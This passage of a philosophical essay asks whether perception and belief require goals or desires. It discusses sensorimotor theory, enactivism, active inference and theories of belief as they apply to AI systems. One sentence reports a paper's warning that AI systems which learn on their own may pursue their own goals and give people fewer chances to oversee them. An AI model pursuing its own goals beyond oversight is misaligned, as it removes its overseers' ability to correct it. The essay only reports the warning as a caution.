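Goals might still enter sensorimotor theory through the idea of mastery. O'Regan and Noë compare a perceiver to a missile's guidance system. When the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts to the right, and a working system is tuned to such changes. They add that mastery makes sense only relative to the system's "behavior and purpose". If the same equipment controlled a fairground ride, the ride might have to lunge and accelerate in ways that would make a missile miss its target.

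So mastery needs a standard of success. In this example, though, engineers set the standard, and the missile itself gains nothing from hitting the aeroplane. The missile may have a target in the sense that its designers built it to bring about a certain state, but a perceiver could presumably have the same mastery with a more modest purpose, such as predicting the next image correctly.

The 2001 theory also distinguishes being tuned to something from being aware of it. A driver deep in conversation can follow a red car without noticing that it is red. To become aware of the colour, the driver must use it in thinking, planning or talking. Planning normally involves goals, but answering a question about the colour can involve no goals except the questioner's. The describer would more clearly fail the theory's other condition, because it receives one photograph at a time and does not explore.

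### People who cannot move

One objection to theories that tie seeing to movement is that paralysed people can see. Noë replies that they have not lost their practical knowledge. Most people with paralysed limbs can still move their eyes and head, and they still understand how moving their eyes to the left would shift the scene. He adds that total paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness, because an image that stays fixed on the retina soon fades. But this fading is probably a kind of sensory fatigue, which would show that the image must move but not that the perceiver must move it.

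Noë also imagines a more extreme case, in which a person is blind and deaf, cannot move, and has no sense of where their limbs are, but still has feeling in their skin. Someone presses a warm spoon against the person's thigh. Noë doubts that the person would perceive a warm object, or even feel the warmth as being on the thigh, and suspects they would feel only warmth. He may be right, but readers who don't already accept the theory may not share the intuition.

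The reply about practical knowledge works best for people who became paralysed after years of moving about. Someone who has hardly ever moved, such as a child born with severe muscle weakness, would be a better test, because it is less clear where that child's practical knowledge would come from.

### Patient D.F. and the two visual streams

The most famous evidence for separating sight from action comes from a woman known as D.F., who lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. She did very badly when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card to the right angle as her hand moved forward and did nearly as well as healthy people.

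She showed the same split with blocks of different widths. Noë reports that she could not show a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she reached for it to pick it up, her grip opened to the right width well before she touched it. People with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem. They can describe an object's position and tilt fairly well, but reach to the wrong place or turn their hand the wrong way.

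Milner and Goodale explained both conditions by dividing the visual system into two streams. The ventral stream runs from the back of the brain to the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious seeing. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe and guides movement. Damage to the ventral stream left D.F. able to post a card whose angle she could not report. Experiments on healthy people seemed to fit this account. In one, Bruce Bridgeman and his colleagues moved a frame that surrounded a stationary target, which made the target seem to jump, but people still pointed to where it really was.

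Later work suggested that the division is less strict. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that D.F.'s grip no longer matched the size of the object she saw when a mirror arrangement left nothing for her to touch at the end of her reach. He suggested that touch had been helping her in earlier tests. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues then tested her with an arrangement in which the object she felt was always the same width, even when the object she saw changed size. Her grip still matched what she saw, so she was not getting the size from touch, although she apparently needed to touch something. Other researchers compared her with a larger group of healthy people and found that her movements were not entirely normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that healthy people use conscious vision to plan movements in a number of situations. The two streams probably do different jobs,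 but they share more than the original account allowed.

Critics of sensorimotor theory argue that even a rough division of this kind is a problem for it, because what people can see does not always match what they can do. Noë replies that the theory never claimed that seeing is for guiding action. On his account, a patient with optic ataxia can misdirect her hand and still understand how the view would change if she moved, while D.F. can direct her hand well and lack some of that understanding. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If how well someone reaches does not show whether they have this understanding, Noë needs some way to detect it other than finding out whether they can see.

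The two visual streams matter less to whether perception can be separated from goals than their fame suggests. Patients with optic ataxia lose some control of their hands, but they still want to pick things up. The evidence shows that conscious sight can be separated from the use of sight to guide movement in people whose goals are intact.

### Meaning for a living thing

The third version of the action-based view began with Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who wrote in 1991 that "perception consists in perceptually guided action". Taken literally, this means that a perceiver must act. Varela, Thompson and, later, Ezequiel Di Paolo also tried to explain why anything matters to an animal. On their account, nothing would matter to an animal that had no needs.

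A living cell's chemistry builds the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps the chemistry together. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), a paper on how engineers might apply these ideas to artificial agents, calls such a system autonomous because its processes keep one another going. The system is also precarious, since it will fall apart if those processes stop. Enactivists infer that some events are good or bad for the cell regardless of what any observer thinks, so nobody has to give it a goal the way engineers gave one to the missile.

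Di Paolo added a requirement called adaptivity. An adaptive organism responds when it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive, and corrects its course before it gets there. A bacterium, for example, swims towards food and away from substances that would interfere with its metabolism. Enactivists call this sense-making. Sugar has the same chemical structure everywhere, but it is food only for organisms that can live on it.

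Of the three versions, only this one requires a perceiver to have motivation of its own. Even so, it requires something closer to a motivational architecture than to goal-directed agency, because a bacterium has states that are better or worse for it but probably doesn't choose movements for their expected effects. Some enactivists have also dropped the requirement that the system be alive. A habit such as smoking can sustain itself while doing nothing for the smoker's survival, and it has its own standard of what counts as going well. A robot with self-sustaining habits might therefore have values of its own without a metabolism.

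The argument is strongest as an account of relevance. Any system that knows a great deal must work out which parts of its knowledge matter now without searching through all of it. An animal's needs solve much of this problem, since a hungry animal already finds food more important than pebbles. *The Problem of Meaning* treats "meaning" and "relevance" as the same thing. But a person can supply relevance from outside by asking a question. If someone asks the describer where the mug is, the mug becomes relevant, even though a wrong answer has no consequences for the describer.

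An enactivist can reply that the describer gets nothing wrong in that case. On this view, its users call the answer a mistake because they wanted the mug, and without them there would be only an output. Burge would disagree, because he does not think accuracy is a kind of usefulness. He would also deny that the bacterium perceives the sugar, just as he denies that an amoeba perceives light. If he is right, having needs is not enough for perception. Whether it is necessary depends on whether a state can be mistaken when nothing is at stake for the system that has it, and the enactivist account of relevance does not settle that.

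## Predictive processing and where goals enter it

Predictive processing treats perception as prediction and correction, and the errors it starts from do not depend on anybody's needs. If someone lifts a milk carton that they expect to be full, and it flies up because it is nearly empty, their expectation was wrong whether or not they had any use for milk. This seems to favour Burge's view that accuracy is its own standard. But several leading theorists in this tradition also treat goals as a kind of prediction, and some argue that a system that predicts without acting cannot really understand anything.

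### Prediction errors and how much they count

A prediction error is the difference between the input the brain predicted and the input it received. In the hierarchy that Drayson and her critics argue about, each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the errors travel upwards. Suppose a woman hears rustling in a hedge. The higher levels predict a cat and the lower levels predict fur and whiskers, but she sees a beak. The errors pass upwards until some level replaces the prediction of a cat with that of a blackbird, which yields better predictions at the levels below. Over a longer period, the same errors adjust the model, so she is slightly more likely to expect a bird next time.

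The brain gives more weight to errors from signals it takes to be more reliable. This reliability is represented by the signal's precision, which is one divided by its variance. Someone going down unfamiliar stairs might expect the next step to be 20 centimetres down but see it at 16. If sight is three times as precise as the expectation, the best estimate is (1 × 20 + 3 × 16) / 4 = 17 centimetres. In poor light the two might be equally precise, and the best estimate would be 18 centimetres. Many predictive theorists think that paying attention to something is the same as raising the precision of the signals about it.

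None of this requires a goal. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network in which each level predicted the level below, and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units came to respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a long one, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the ends of a long line predict its middle, leaving little prediction error for these units to signal. The network had no preferences and took no actions. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy applied the same principle to "perception and action and everything mental in between", but his account of perception does not depend on the rest.

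Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, notes that the theory's basic toolkit contains "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", and thinks this makes it a poor theory of the whole mind. He also doubts that passing on only errors saves the brain as much work as the theory's advocates suppose. For example, someone might open the front door and find an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain will need many more guesses. If the signal carries enough detail to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent the original input instead. But Klein accepts that narrower models such as Rao and Ballard's succeed, and goal-free perception requires only that narrower success.

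### Free energy

Active inference, which Karl Friston developed with Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and others, extends predictive processing to action. *A tale of two densities* complains that writers keep confusing it with theories like Hohwy's, which centre on the brain. Its basic quantity is variational free energy, which *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) defines in a form equivalent to this:

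*F* = Σ *Q*(*s*) × (ln *Q*(*s*) − ln *P*(*o*, *s*))

Here *s* is a state of the world that the system cannot observe directly, such as whether a fruit is ripe, and *o* is what it observes. *P*(*o*, *s*) is the probability that the system's model gives to that state and that observation occurring together. *Q*(*s*) is the probability the system currently gives to the state, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all the possible states. The same quantity can be rearranged:

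*F* = *D*(*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s* | *o*)) − ln *P*(*o*)

*P*(*s* | *o*) is the belief that the model and the observation together justify. *D* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, weighted by the first set, of the logarithm of the ratio of each state's first probability to its second. *D* is zero if the two sets agree and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln *P*(*o*), is called surprise, and is larger for less likely observations. Because *D* is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise. Perceiving well means matching *Q*(*s*) to *P*(*s* | *o*), which lowers free energy until it equals surprise.

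Suppose a fruit is ripe with probability 0.5, and looking at it gives the right answer 80% of the time. The fruit looks ripe. In the model, the probability that a fruit is ripe and looks ripe is 0.4, and the probability that it is unripe and looks ripe is 0.1. If the system keeps its original belief of 0.5 that the fruit is ripe, its free energy is 0.92. If it moves to 0.8, free energy falls to its minimum of 0.69. If it becomes overconfident and moves to 0.95, free energy rises to 0.79. Whether the system likes ripe fruit doesn't enter the calculation, so the right belief is 0.8 for a hungry animal, an animal that has just eaten, or a system that has never eaten anything.

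An animal can also reduce the mismatch by changing what it observes. In *Neural representation in active inference* (2023), Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a creature under the midday sun. It could correctly predict sunburn and dehydration and still die. If it instead keeps predicting a body temperature of 37°C, that prediction works like a thermostat setting, and the heat produces an error that the creature can remove by finding shade.

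The same paper shows how this affects perception by simulating a finger whose only property is its angle. In the first version, the system had no preferred angle and could not move the finger. The finger was upright, and the system initially estimated that it was horizontal but corrected the estimate after about 100 steps. In the second version, the system had a prior expectation that the finger would be horizontal, and it moved the finger until it was. In the third version, the system had the same expectation but could not move the finger, and its estimate settled between the finger's real angle and the preferred one.

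So perception worked by itself, and adding a goal without the means to pursue it made perception less accurate. This error is a more extreme form of the wishful seeing that Balcetis and Dunning reported. It also depends on where the modeller puts the goal. The finger's preferred angle was an expectation about its present state, so it biased the estimate of that state, which a goal about the future need not do.

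### Expected free energy and the fruit

To plan, a system has to compare actions whose results it has not yet observed. Active inference scores each action by its expected free energy, *G*. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a formula that, for a single action *a*, comes to this:

*G*(*a*) = −Σ *Q*(*o* | *a*) × *D*(*Q*(*s* | *o*, *a*) ‖ *Q*(*s* | *a*)) − Σ *Q*(*o* | *a*) × ln *C*(*o*)

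*Q*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the system assigns to each observation if it takes action *a*. *Q*(*s* | *a*) is its belief about the state before that observation and *Q*(*s* | *o*, *a*) is its belief afterwards, so the first sum is the amount it expects to learn. Goals enter through *C*(*o*), a set of probabilities that represent how much the system prefers each observation. The second sum penalises actions that lead to observations with a low *C*. A system usually favours the action with the lowest *G*. *Scaling active inference* (2019) points out that there is no separate reward signal, because every observation has some prior probability.

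The system that looked at the fruit can now either eat it or leave it. Eating it produces a sweet taste if it is ripe and a bitter taste if it isn't, and leaving it produces no taste. The system's preferences are 0.7 for sweetness, 0.28 for no taste, and 0.02 for bitterness.

After a "ripe" look, the system assigns probability 0.8 to sweetness and 0.2 to bitterness. The penalty is 0.36 for sweetness (−ln 0.7) and 3.91 for bitterness (−ln 0.02), so the expected penalty is 1.07. Tasting also settles whether the fruit is ripe, and subtracting 0.50 for that information gives eating a score of about 0.57. Leaving the fruit provides no information and scores 1.27 (−ln 0.28), so the system eats. After an "unripe" look, bitterness is more likely and eating scores 2.70. Leaving still scores 1.27, so the system leaves the fruit.

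Giving all three results a probability of one third removes the preferences. Every result then has the same penalty, 1.10, so only the information counts.

| Preferences | What the look showed | *G* for eating | *G* for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet 0.7, nothing 0.28, bitter 0.02 | Ripe | 0.57 | 1.27 | Eat |
| Sweet 0.7, nothing 0.28, bitter 0.02 | Unripe | 2.70 | 1.27 | Leave |
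| One third each | Ripe or unripe | 0.60 | 1.10 | Eat |

Without preferences, the system eats even a fruit that is probably bitter, because eating it provides information. It would have no reason to eat only if it were already certain about the fruit. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) states the general result that a system without preferences maximises the information it expects to gain. Such a system still chooses actions for their expected effects, so it is a goal-directed agent on the definition used here if learning counts as something it is organised to bring about.

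To make the system passive, one has to remove the step that selects actions. It would still observe the fruit and arrive at 0.8. Its preferences could stay, since nothing would use them. Engineers could build the describer this way, with a model that estimates what is in a picture and no way to compare the consequences of its answers. The mathematics of active inference therefore allows an estimator without goals. Friston and his colleagues can still deny that a brain could be one, or that such an estimator would understand what it estimates.

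Active inference counts more things as actions than most people would. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* proposes that what someone consciously perceives can change only through active inference, and it counts any policy-guided control of precision as active inference. A man staring at an ambiguous drawing while his attention drifts between its two readings would be acting in this sense. The paper adds that it might be impossible to stop all such activity without making a person wholly unconscious. If this is right, human perception may involve selecting actions even in someone lying still. But this is a hypothesis about changes in conscious experience, and the 0.8 in the fruit example requires no shift of attention.

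Theorists also sometimes apply the mathematics from the outside. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* describes the claim as saying that living things which persist can be described *as if* they minimise free energy. On that reading, a bacterium's "preferences" are just the conditions it usually stays in. This is a weaker sense of having goals than the one in the fruit example, where the system compares the outcomes of eating the fruit and leaving it. A reader who misses this difference can easily move from "everything alive minimises free energy" to "everything alive has goals".

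A programmer chose the values in *C* (0.7, 0.28 and 0.02), much as engineers gave the missile its target. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that minimising expected free energy could nevertheless give an artificial agent a norm of its own. It also raises the objection that a program like this may be only a model of an autonomous agent, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Enactivists would probably ask what happens to the system if it eats only bitter fruit, and in this case its scores get worse.

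### The dark room

People find a dark, silent room dreadful after a few hours. If brains exist to minimise prediction error, people should prefer such a room to anywhere else, because nothing happens there that they could fail to predict. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why a creature that only minimised prediction error would ever leave one.

Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict because it gets steadily worse. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". A system could forecast its own starvation without error and still have no reason to leave the room.

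Another reply is that leaving the room lets a creature learn, so it makes fewer errors in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising expected free energy leads naturally to exploration of this kind. The fruit example supports this, since the system without preferences ate whenever tasting was informative. But that system had no preference between sweetness and bitterness, and curiosity of this sort would get a creature out of the room but give it no particular reason to look for food. Sun and Firestone add that people ride rollercoasters, read poetry and give to charity, and it is hard to believe all of this is training in prediction.

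Friston replies that the room is surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that surprise is always relative to a model, and that evolution has given animals models in which they are rarely dehydrated or short of sugar. A person who stays in the room is in a state people do not expect to be in. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect to be there.

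This does explain why people leave the room, but Sun and Firestone worry that it would explain anything. It could explain dancing, for example, by saying that people predict they won't stand still. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves though nobody rewards them for it, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, which Chomsky thought was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone also raise a puzzle about thirst. If a thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking, she can remove the error by fetching some water or, with less effort, by ceasing to predict that she will drink. Making the prediction impossible to revise would help, but people on hunger strike or keeping a religious fast do seem to revise such predictions.

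Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that precision determines whether an organism resolves a prediction error by changing its expectation or by acting. The body's expectation of adequate sugar is innate and very precise, so an animal in a famine keeps that expectation and looks for food. In a hunger striker, political expectations have temporarily become more precise than bodily ones. A girl who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may work harder or may lower her opinion of herself. If she lowers it, something that worked as a goal has become an ordinary belief. They also deny that the theory is empty, because once a scientist has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, its behaviour must follow from minimising error over the long term, and that can turn out to be false.

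I think this answers the charge of emptiness only where researchers can identify the initial expectations independently of the behaviour those expectations are supposed to explain. That is feasible for blood sugar but much harder for dancing.

The solution to the dark room problem matters for separability. Minimising prediction error does not by itself give a creature any reason to eat, so theorists have to add either a value for information or expectations about staying alive that resist revision. Both additions can be left out. Van de Cruys and his co-authors hold that there is "no essential difference" between goals and predictions, but even if one kind of state serves as both, a system could have many predictions and none that resist revision strongly enough to drive action, as was the case with Rao and Ballard's network.

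### The case against passive AI

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) accept that brains and generative AI systems both learn models by predicting data, but argue that the models differ because they serve different purposes. An animal uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to capture how the animal's own actions will affect what it senses. The animal constantly tests its best model by acting. The paper concludes that this testing provides an essential foundation for genuine understanding, and that passively trained systems lack that foundation.

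Andy Clark, who co-wrote that paper, made the argument more plainly in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He observes that seeing his cat goes along with seeing his furniture, though neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. An animal that has to act needs to know which connections are causal, and it finds out by intervening. A language model gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of what people have done. Clark compares it to someone who has a library of every past experiment but can never run one. He adds that many human predictions concern hunger, thirst and the state of the body, and that these matter to people because their survival depends on them.

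A follow-up, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, emphasises that current training does not let a model choose what it reads or ignores. An animal's model, by contrast, has good and bad built into it from the start. Pezzulo and colleagues also suggest that learning only from human data may limit a model to what people have already found out and expressed. They describe three ways forward for robots: more passive training on bigger datasets, learning by acting on the world, and learning by acting together with people. They prefer interaction, but warn that systems that learn on their own may pursue their own goals and give people fewer chances to oversee them.

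The point about cause and correlation is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A system can intervene on the world without caring about the result. A machine that pressed levers at random would get the data it needed to separate causes from correlations, and randomised trials work for much the same reason. The learner also doesn't always have to intervene itself. A medical student can learn that a drug works by reading that patients given it at random recovered sooner, without treating anybody. Clark's library contains the results of experiments, but its reader can't check a new idea.

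The point about hunger and thirst, by contrast, does concern goals. It would show that knowledge matters to an animal in a way that it does not matter to the describer. But a person can understand a sentence about a glacier that has no effect on their life. To show that understanding requires needs, Pezzulo and his co-authors would have to explain why understanding such a sentence still depends on needs, perhaps because the person first learned words like "cold" and "heavy" through a body that had them.

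Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that a child handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to a model the child already has. Engineers often build current robots in the reverse order, starting with a language model and adding vision and movement. The paper also describes how brains reuse navigation circuits for more abstract problems. When rats learned to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached a certain pitch, cells in regions that usually track the animal's location fired at particular pitches instead.

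This is good evidence about how animals acquired their models, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does not rule out other routes. According to the paper, nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and passive and active learners might arrive at similar representations of space, for example. The 2025 article had already allowed that agency might be unnecessary given enough varied data. Both are noticeably more cautious than the 2024 paper, which uses the word "essential". *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further in the other direction, arguing that language models already have an indirect connection to the world because they extract models of it from what people write.

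### Language models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) uses active inference to reach a different conclusion, that animals and language models differ mostly in degree. It compares training to perception, with text as the sensory input. This input is like a lifetime of overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. A listener like that would have trouble telling current affairs from the plot of a fantasy novel. According to the paper, this helps to explain why models present false statements as fact.

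They also argue that a language model acts, because its output ends up on web pages, in other software, in plans that people carry out and in how people think. Some of the results appear in the text used to train later models, so output feeds back into input. In 2023 this loop was slow and patchy, since developers trained a new model only about once a year. The paper predicts that it will tighten through more model-written text in training data, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and eventually models that keep learning as they are used. It counts web search and reinforcement learning from human feedback as minimal versions of the loop, because they let a model encounter some results of its own output, though most of what it does after release still does not reach the next round of training.

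If the loop closes, they predict that models will become more aware of themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security screens could find themselves by waving a hand. They also predict that models will develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post that presents Kulveit's ideas less formally, gives an example of how this might happen. A model finds a good way of explaining a formula. Many people learn it, and it spreads to papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on that text, the computation that produced the explanation now predicts the text well, so training strengthens it.

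The world has moved closer to the model's predictions, but nothing in this story chose the explanation in order to bring that about. The post says that the process does not require the model to want or intend anything. It is more like the spread of a catchy tune than the system deciding whether to eat the fruit. A base model draws each next word from the probabilities it has calculated, without comparing what different words would lead to. Closing the loop gives it more influence on its future input, but it would still need a way to select outputs for their effects to have goals in the sense used here.

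Kulveit and his co-authors have good reason to treat the lack of experiments that Clark points to as an engineering problem, since developers can let a model act and train it on what happens. Their answer to his point about needs is weaker. According to the post, some predictions in animals are fixed and so work like wants. Training to predict text adjusts whatever predicts badly, and a faster feedback loop would not by itself give a model anything like the body's fixed prediction that its temperature will be 37°C.

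## Whether meaning and belief require desire

Active inference makes little distinction between what an animal expects and what it wants. A tradition going back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume treats belief and desire as separate things that work together. If Hume was right, it should be possible to have beliefs without desires, so the describer could believe that the mug is behind the laptop without wanting anything. Many later philosophers accept the distinction but reject this conclusion, because they think a state counts as a belief only if it can combine with desires to produce action.

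### Hume's separation

Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) states the resulting theory, that two distinct states together explain an action: a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at a party. He will presumably stay at home, but someone with the same belief who wanted to see Sally would go.

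Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's list differs from what the shopper bought, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list differs from what he bought, the mistake is in what he bought. Philosophers often compare beliefs to the detective's list and desires to the shopper's.

Some philosophers think a single mental state can both represent the world, as a belief does, and motivate action, as a desire does. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, they call such states "besires" and have moral beliefs particularly in mind. For example, believing that one must give $200 to Oxfam may already be a motive for giving it. But the belief that a mug is behind a laptop does not motivate anyone by itself, so besires, if they exist, do little to show that a system that only describes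 what it sees must have desires.

The argument from Hume has a larger gap. Jay's case suggests that any belief can go with any desire, but it doesn't follow that beliefs can exist with no desires at all. Similarly, a shop can do without any particular customer but still needs some customers. Aristotle seems to have thought that creatures with senses also have desires. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* reports his view that such creatures are subject to hunger and thirst, which he counted as desires.

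### Beliefs as guides to action

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927) he considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He suggested that the chicken's belief that these caterpillars are poisonous might simply be a set of actions that are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Nothing would be useful to a chicken that had no interests, so on this account it would have no beliefs.

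Ramsey also worked out how to measure the strength of a belief. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), a traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who would know. Let *r* be what it is worth to her to reach the right place, *w* what it is worth to reach the wrong one, and *p* her confidence in the road. Asking is worth *r* minus the cost of the detour. Pressing on is worth *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*. If *f* is the cost of the longest detour she would accept, the two are equal at that point, which gives:

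*p* = 1 − *f* / (*r* − *w*)

If the right place is worth £50 to her, the wrong place is worth nothing, and she would accept a detour that costs her £10, then her confidence is 0.8. If she didn't care where she ended up, *r* and *w* would be equal and she would accept no detour, however doubtful she was. The formula would then divide zero by zero.

So Ramsey's method can't measure the beliefs of someone who has no preferences, but she may still have beliefs. Similarly, an astronaut in orbit still has mass even though bathroom scales there read zero. The system that looked at the fruit could reach 0.8 without using any preferences. But a follower of Ramsey can fairly ask what makes that number a degree of belief that the fruit is ripe rather than just an entry in a calculation.

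The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. Functionalists included desires in their account of belief because behaviourists had failed without them. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens, 2014) explains the objection to behaviourism that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised in 1957. A behaviourist might say that believing it is raining consists partly in being disposed to use an umbrella, but someone who enjoys getting wet can have the belief without the disposition. The behaviourist cannot account for this person without mentioning what they want, and behaviourism was supposed to explain wants in terms of behaviour too.

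On a strict version of the functionalist definition, only a system with desires can have beliefs, while on a lenient version, a belief need only be a state that would guide action if combined with desires. The describer has no beliefs on the strict version but might have them on the lenient one, because an engineer could connect its answer about the mug to a robot that was trying to fetch the mug. Hume's distinction doesn't settle which version is right.

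### Interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett approached belief by asking how one person works out what another believes. If a man walks to the fridge, he may want beer and think there is beer inside, or want milk and think there is milk inside. Only the rest of his behaviour will narrow down the possibilities. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together.

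For Dennett, a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position. This makes belief and desire inseparable, but it also makes both easy to have. A user could predict the describer's answer by supposing that it sees the mug and wants to reply correctly. On Dennett's view, that may be enough for it to have a belief and a desire.

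The supposed desire adds very little to this prediction, however, because the user could make the same prediction by assuming only that the describer reports what is in the picture. A chess program, by contrast, finds new ways to win whenever its opponent blocks the old ones, so somebody who ignored its goal would struggle to predict its moves. An interpretationist could therefore attribute a desire only when doing so helps with prediction. The describer would then have at most a belief, and Davidson would probably deny it even that.

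*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies theories of this kind to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to write plans and memories in English and then act on them. It concludes that such systems could have both beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. The main doubt concerns theories that define mental states by how human minds in particular are organised. Unlike the describer, though, a language agent has its goals written down in a file.

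### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), objected to defining mental states through behaviour. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. They lack the physical equipment to behave, and they have no disposition to behave either. One of them might see a dark cloud, expect rain, hope the cloud will pass and be disappointed when it rains, all without any outward sign.

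Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers is aimed at the most popular theory of desire, that wanting something means being disposed to act to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure instead. If the story is coherent, it separates perception, thought and desire from bodily action, which is a problem for any theory that requires a perceiver to be able to move. But Strawson gave the Weather Watchers desires from the start, so the story as it stands does not show that thought could exist without desire.

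Strawson's Weather Watchers may still have agency. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson is concerned with public behaviour, not with mental activities like arithmetic. A Weather Watcher might count the seconds between lightning and thunder to find out how far away the storm is. It would then be choosing a mental action for its expected effect, which is enough for goal-directed agency.

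Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* argues that thinking always involves goal-directed agency. Suppose someone wonders whether anything is knowable by reflection alone, thinks about the question and realises that they exist. On Smith's account, they have satisfied a desire by doing something. Smith concludes that if we have any contentful thoughts, we are agents. But the argument starts with a curious person, so it shows only that anyone who conducts an inquiry is an agent. It leaves open whether a creature without any desires could see rain and believe that it is raining.

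Testing that requires imagining beings without desires. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, takes the first step by imagining "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. He thinks they could still want things, since they could still set standards for the weather and note whether it met them. But they could not want things without the capacity for belief, because wanting something to be the case requires an idea of what it is for things to be the case. He adds that the capacity for belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

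Suppose, then, that a watcher loses its standards as well. It expects rain when it sees a dark cloud and stops expecting it when the sky clears. It also concludes that if the valley is under the cloud, the valley is getting wet. It has no preference about any of this. The watcher still seems to have beliefs, at least of a simple kind, because its expectation of rain depends on what the sky looks like and leads to conclusions about the valley, whereas imagined rain need do neither. In people, believing that it is raining also differs from imagining it because believers take umbrellas, but that is only part of the difference. The watcher has no reason of its own to think about the valley in particular, which is the enactivists' problem of relevance again, but somebody else's question could supply one, as it does for the describer.

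### How critics answer

Some critics deny that Strawson's original creatures have desires. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, whose version of this reply is discussed in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), hold that someone can desire something only if they have not ruled out every action as a way of bringing it about. The post objects that this makes desires vanish and reappear too easily. A magnetic field does not stop existing when somebody breaks the only compass, and a desire might also persist when nothing shows its effects. The post still concludes that nobody would have reason to attribute desires to creatures like these.

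If the Weather Watchers have no desires, as this reply claims, but still see clouds and expect rain, then the reply unexpectedly supports separability. They would have perception and belief without desire, which is more than Strawson set out to show. A critic who wants to avoid this conclusion has to deny that they have beliefs too, and will need a separate argument for that.

Other critics say that the Weather Watchers have a disposition to act, because they would act if they could. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, defends the general principle that desire brings a disposition to act, even when the desire is for one's child to pass an exam without help. Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates this with a heap of the chemicals that make up a human body. The heap would applaud at the end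 of an opera if someone organised it into a person, but it has no disposition to applaud. Strawson adds that being disposed to acquire a disposition is not the same as having it. According to Milligan, Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, considered this a quibble. Milligan thinks the distinction matters, because without it Gandhi would count as having had a disposition to commit murder, since he would have done so if he had come to think murder desirable.

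The describer passed the lenient test for belief only because of what its answer would do in a robot, so Strawson's limit on dispositions also seems to threaten it. But the chemicals would have to be completely rearranged to become a person, whereas the engineer could leave the describer's internal state unchanged and add something that used it. An engine on a workbench can drive a car in the same sense, because it only needs to be installed.

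Strawson would not have accepted the describer as a believer. In *Mental Reality* he argues that only beings with experiences have mental properties, so a machine that sorts circles from squares without experiencing anything has no mental ability, even if its inner workings closely resemble the ones people use. He says he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". Readers who share this intuition will think the Weather Watchers show what conscious creatures could do without behaving, but little about machines that experience nothing.

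### Millikan on function

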